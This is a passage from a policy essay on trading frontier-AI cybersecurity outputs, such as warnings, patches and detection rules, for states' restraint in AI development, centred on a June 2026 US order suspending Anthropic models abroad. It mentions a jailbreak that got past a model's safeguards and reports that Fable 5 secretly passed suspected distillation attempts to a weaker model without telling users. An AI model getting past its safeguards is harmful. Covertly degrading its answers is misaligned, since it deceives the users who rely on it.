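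Foreign governments would take part later, through links with bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and perhaps the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). Hersman considers a fully joint international centre too complex and slow to negotiate. The plan does not call for any state to restrain its AI development, so it is relevant to the bargain mainly as a possible source of warnings and a model for handling secret ones.

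### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its restricted Mythos 5 model with added safeguards. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order covered those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide but kept its older models available.

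Officials acted after learning of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Allies got no exemption. Britain asked for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The same article says that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access without notice, though it also says ENISA's access was still under discussion days earlier. The EU had to negotiate with the US government, not Anthropic, to get the models back. On 30 June Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to approved US government bodies and Glasswing participants, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

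The European Commission's spokesperson said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026).

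Others talked about reducing their dependence. According to Erkul Dayanc (2026), in *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance*, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify". Britain's AI minister pointed to a £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, according to *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* in the Estonian magazine Arvutimaailm. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, found French politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella calling for AI sovereignty.

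### What the order did to each kind of offer

**Hosted access** lost the most. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign users and could not, so a recipient now has to judge the provider's government as well as the provider. Governments still want access, and the Commission's July 2026 action plan aims to set up structured ways of getting it. According to the German Marshall Fund, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked at the June G7 summit for a US-led coalition with binding rules and structured access for members. A coalition might make a sudden cut-off less likely, but American companies would still run the models under American law.

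Having the model itself became more attractive, because a copy on a state's own computers would have kept working. But Anthropic doesn't offer copies of Mythos 5 to anyone, and few states could build an equivalent. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* lists Europe's obstacles as lagging companies, too few large data centres and too little power. Semafor's *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7* puts the reported valuation of Mistral, France's leading AI company, at about a fortieth of Anthropic's.

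Open models, which anyone can download and run, are the more likely route. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate that they trail the best closed models by six to nine months. It also warns that countries may turn to Chinese systems if the United States can withhold American ones at will. If the estimate holds, states that hold back from frontier development could soon run something close to Mythos, and so could their attackers.

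Outputs were more durable in one respect, since a patch or detection rule that a hospital had already installed kept working on 13 June. Some evidence suggests that human channels also survived. Carney said there was still "a good flow of information" with American officials, and the German Marshall Fund judged that trust between European and American cyber defenders held. Neither remark establishes whether warnings kept arriving, and Carney was talking about discussions of AI, not lists of hostile addresses.

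The supply of new outputs can end as abruptly as access to the models. The US government did not publish the June 2026 order. Descriptions of it mention access to the models but not findings made with them, though another order could cover findings. FIRST suspended Huawei because of US export rules. In June 2026, Axios relayed a report that the US government had stopped sharing key information about election threats with its own state officials.

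The officials quoted above asked for fair treatment, reliable access or technology of their own, and none asked for a better supply of warnings. The order gave states a reason to prefer outputs to access, but the officials' governments mostly concluded that they should depend less on foreign providers of any kind.

### The case for sending only outputs

O'Keefe sets a useful test for any benefit: a recipient should not be able to break the agreement and keep assets that help it do what the agreement forbids. According to Justen, Atoms for Peace may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons by allowing this. Chips and model weights (the files that make up a trained model) fail the test. Outputs pass easily, because a state that quits keeps only repaired computers and old warnings, most of which soon go out of date.

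A state that receives only a model's outputs cannot jailbreak the model. The June shutdown began with a trick that required sending requests to the model, so a state that received only findings would not have given officials that reason to act.

The outputs have limited use for building AI. Developers can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, a process called distillation, and Davaslioglu and Kompella needed only 3,635 detection rules to improve a small rule-writing model. A state could do the same with a provider's rules, but it would get a better model for writing detection rules, far short of a frontier system.

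Outputs are also cheaper to share than access. The provider pays once to find a flaw or write a rule, and sending it to a hundredth country costs almost nothing. With hosted access, every query uses computing power, and somebody has to vet and monitor each user. Anthropic had given about 200 organisations access to Mythos after two months of lobbying by those that wanted it, while Shadowserver sends free reports to more than 9,000.

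The recipient needs no AI specialists. A clinic can install an update, and a filtering service can block a hostile domain, without anyone knowing an AI model was involved. Outputs are also easier to offer to a rival than the model itself, as the orbital data show. Washington could hardly give Beijing access to Mythos, but it might tell Beijing about a flaw in software that both countries' power companies use.

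### Warnings that reach the attackers

A warning is more likely to leak when more states receive it. If each recipient has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking a given warning, a figure assumed here for illustration, the chance that at least one does is 18 per cent with ten recipients and 64 per cent with fifty. With the 135 countries whose national teams receive Shadowserver's reports, it is 93 per cent. A lower rate would still make a leak likely with enough recipients. Some recipients may also use the warning to attack other states themselves.

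The damage from a leaked warning depends on what it reveals. An attacker who learns that defenders are blocking an address will switch to another, but would have done so soon anyway. Leaked details of an unpatched flaw are far more dangerous. Once a patch is public, secrecy protects little because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. Axios reports that Mythos Preview needed 31 minutes to produce its first demonstration attack on a recently disclosed Windows flaw. A provider could therefore send most warnings to everyone and restrict only those about flaws that have no patch.

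For these, even a notice that doesn't describe the flaw, like the one about Palo Alto Networks firewalls in 2024, is riskier now. An attacker who learns that a particular product has a serious flaw can use a strong model to search for it. Early notices make most sense when attackers are already using the flaw, since the main attackers would learn nothing new from a leak.

### What a recipient was never told

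A state that gets ten warnings a week cannot tell whether the provider had ten to send or fifty. Justen observes that a state can easily tell when it has received cash, but that less tangible benefits need more credible promises. The provider may also have a motive to withhold warnings, because an agency that breaks into foreign networks has a reason to keep quiet about some of the flaws it knows. Axios relayed a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the US National Security Agency to help it use Mythos in offensive operations.

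Recipients can detect some omissions. A national team could put a decoy server with a known weakness on the internet and time how long the alert takes to arrive. It could also ask the provider for a public ledger like Anthropic's, with the details of each finding released a year later, and then check which findings came late or went only to others. Neither method would reveal a finding that the provider never recorded. Justen suggests international oversight bodies and mutual inspection to make such promises more credible. Inspectors could in principle see the unsent findings too, if the provider's intelligence services gave them access.

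Hosted access lets the state search for flaws itself, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. According to the Stimson Center, Fable 5 at its release passed suspected distillation attempts to a weaker model without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later. A provider could use a similar hidden restriction to stop one country's users from finding a particular flaw, and those users would conclude that the software was sound.

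### Warnings that need the recipient's own data

An outside scan can find a vulnerable server, but finding an intruder already inside a ministry usually requires the ministry's logs, which contain personal information and may reveal state secrets. Swire argues in *AI such as Mythos Preview raises the urgency of cross-border flows* that defenders need data from many countries to detect threats, notice intruders gaining greater privileges on a network, and run test attacks. Laws that keep data inside a country hinder this work. In an earlier article, Swire and a co-author found that limits on cross-border transfers would impair 13 of the 14 main controls in a widely used security standard.

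The count of 13 does not indicate how badly each control would suffer, and some of Swire's research had a co-author from CrowdStrike, a security company whose business relies on customers' data. But the difficulty is real. Swire's remedies, a legal safe harbour or an exception for security data, would let a hospital send its logs abroad legally but would not reassure a government that fears the country receiving them. Swire presumes that states would not share with adversaries, and a state that gave up frontier AI under pressure might well see the provider as an adversary.

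The provider can often send the recipient a detection rule rather than collect its data. The recipient can then test the rule on its own logs and report only the false alarms. This works for attacks that somebody has already described. A new kind of intrusion leaves traces that no rule covers yet, so an AI system would have to examine the raw records to find them. Hosted access has the same limit, because the records still go to the provider's computers.

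The provider can examine widely used software for flaws without any of the recipient's data, but it needs that data to catch some intruders. An output-only offer is therefore much more complete for repairing software than for catching intruders. States that also want to catch intruders will have to share data, run a capable model domestically, or accept that they will miss some intrusions.

Hersman's rules for the fusion centre could make sharing more acceptable. Companies would contribute signs of hostile activity but not logs that identify users, and agencies could not use the data to punish or prosecute the contributors. A state would want similar written limits, including a ban on passing its data to the provider's intelligence services, but it could not easily check whether the provider followed them.

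### Recipients without staff

More than fifty countries had no working national response team in 2024, and many system owners elsewhere ignore the alerts they get. According to the Stimson Center, Mythos, one of the most advanced tools, is very good at finding flaws but does nothing to solve the problem of patching them. Extra warnings would mainly benefit states that already have people to act on them.

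Companies and other organisations show signs of this pattern. The German Marshall Fund says the average time to repair a flaw fell by about 47 per cent in 2025 as AI scanning spread. In Verizon's data, organisations fully fixed a smaller share of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025 than in 2024. Both can be true if well-staffed organisations got faster while others left more flaws open.

This is a serious objection to outputs, but the alternatives require more of a state. A state using a hosted model needs people to write queries, judge the answers and make repairs, and a state that runs its own model also needs engineers and computers. Some outputs, such as updates that install themselves, need no staff. If hosted AI systems learned to do much of a response team's work, such as sorting alerts and contacting owners, a state with three analysts might gain more from access than from any number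 of reports, though it would have to trust a foreign system to act inside its networks.

### A reward that everyone gets

A benefit can reward restraint only if states that show no restraint go without it. EPSS scores and public patches cannot serve as rewards because everyone has them. Orbital data cannot either, because the United States shares it to protect its own satellites as well as other countries'. The more a warning helps everybody, the less useful it is as a reward for restraint.

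Withholding warnings from one state can endanger others. Criminals can use a hijacked server in an excluded state to attack a hospital in a member state, and the two countries may share suppliers. Withholding is also a weak threat. If a member breaks its promise and resumes frontier development, cutting off its warnings would make the provider's own networks less safe, so the member may reasonably expect the warnings to continue.

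Dividing the outputs into public and members-only tiers addresses much of this problem. Everyone would get patches, indicators and rules for common threats, while members would also get services that mostly benefit one country, such as a search for flaws in its own tax software or help cleaning up after an attack. The provider should never delay a public warning to make membership more attractive, because that would harm the people the public tier exists to protect. The private services also have some effect beyond the country receiving them, but withholding them from a state exposes others far less than withholding public warnings would.

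Whether this offer is enough depends on what the state gives up. The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* judges that medium-sized economies probably cannot build frontier AI on their own, so many states would give up something they could not do anyway, and good security services might satisfy them. China would give up a great deal, and Justen doubts that ordinary benefits could persuade it. Justen thinks the United States might have to share power, for example by giving others a say over its most advanced systems.

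Justen also warns that generous offers could lead states to speed up their AI programmes to have more to bargain away. Offering warnings is less likely to do this than offering money or chips, because few governments would build an AI industry just to trade it for warnings.

### Designs between reports and access

None of the proposals works out an offer built around warnings, but their parts can be combined with the kinds of sharing already in use. The table compares four designs that would give a state more than raw reports and less than a model:

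| Design | What the state reveals | What it keeps if the provider stops | Can it reward restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested rules with response steps | Almost nothing | Rules that work until attackers change their methods | Barely, since most rules help everyone |
| Warnings tailored to its systems | A list of the software it uses | Repairs already made | Yes |
| Funded staff | Little about its networks | Trained people, if it can pay them | Yes |
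| Joint analysis centre | Whatever its analysts bring to the centre | Trained analysts and their contacts | Yes |

**Tested rules with response steps** are the easiest option to start. Each rule would come with its results on the provider's data, a harmless simulated attack to test it, an expiry date, and instructions for the person who sees the alarm. The instructions may matter most, given how much Mirian's redesigned notices raised the patch rate. Language models can also write them cheaply, though a person should test the steps before thousands of hospitals follow them.

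To receive tailored warnings, a state must tell the provider what software it runs. The provider could then scan an unusual payroll program for flaws, or tell a ministry that a new flaw affects the version it uses. An inventory of a country's systems is valuable to an attacker, so the state might list products and versions without saying which institution uses them. It could also add products it does not have to the list, which would waste some of the provider's effort, but a thief would learn less from it. To have software written inside the country searched for flaws, the state would have to give the provider the source code.

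**Funded staff** help with every kind of warning, including those from other sources. O'Keefe's menu already offers training and cash, though neither specifically for security. The main weakness is that a donor can stop paying salaries as easily as a provider can cut off a model. Justen mentions escrow, in which a neutral party holds valuable resources that a government loses if it breaks its word. A provider could put several years of salaries in escrow at the start, and the recipient would collect them if the warnings stopped. Companies could also adapt Hersman's idea of rotating staff between companies and government by lending engineers to national teams that cannot match private pay, but a team should not depend on borrowed people for its daily work.

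A joint centre would give a state the best view of what is being withheld from it. The state's analysts would work beside the provider's, put questions to the model under supervision, and see how the centre decides which findings to send out. They could take home versions of the findings with the secret parts removed, which intelligence agencies call tear-line products. But the centre Hersman proposes would rely on staff with security clearances, and Hersman expects them to be US citizens. The June order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, so visiting analysts at an American centre would have lost access to the model on the same evening as everyone else. A centre in a third country would have the same problem if an American company hosted the model.

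A regional centre owned by its members might last longer. It could collect warnings from several providers, check them against local logs that never leave the region, and employ specialists that small members can't afford alone. It would receive only what the providers chose to send, but it could compare their warnings and notice when a provider stopped sending them.

States could also make the exchange in stages, as Justen suggests for agreements between parties that distrust each other. A state would first halt its frontier programme without dismantling it, while the provider met targets that the state could check, such as reporting a flaw within a set number of hours of finding it. If the provider missed the targets, the state could restart its programme. The other parties would get weaker restraint during this stage, because a halted programme is much easier to restart than one whose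 staff and chips have gone elsewhere.
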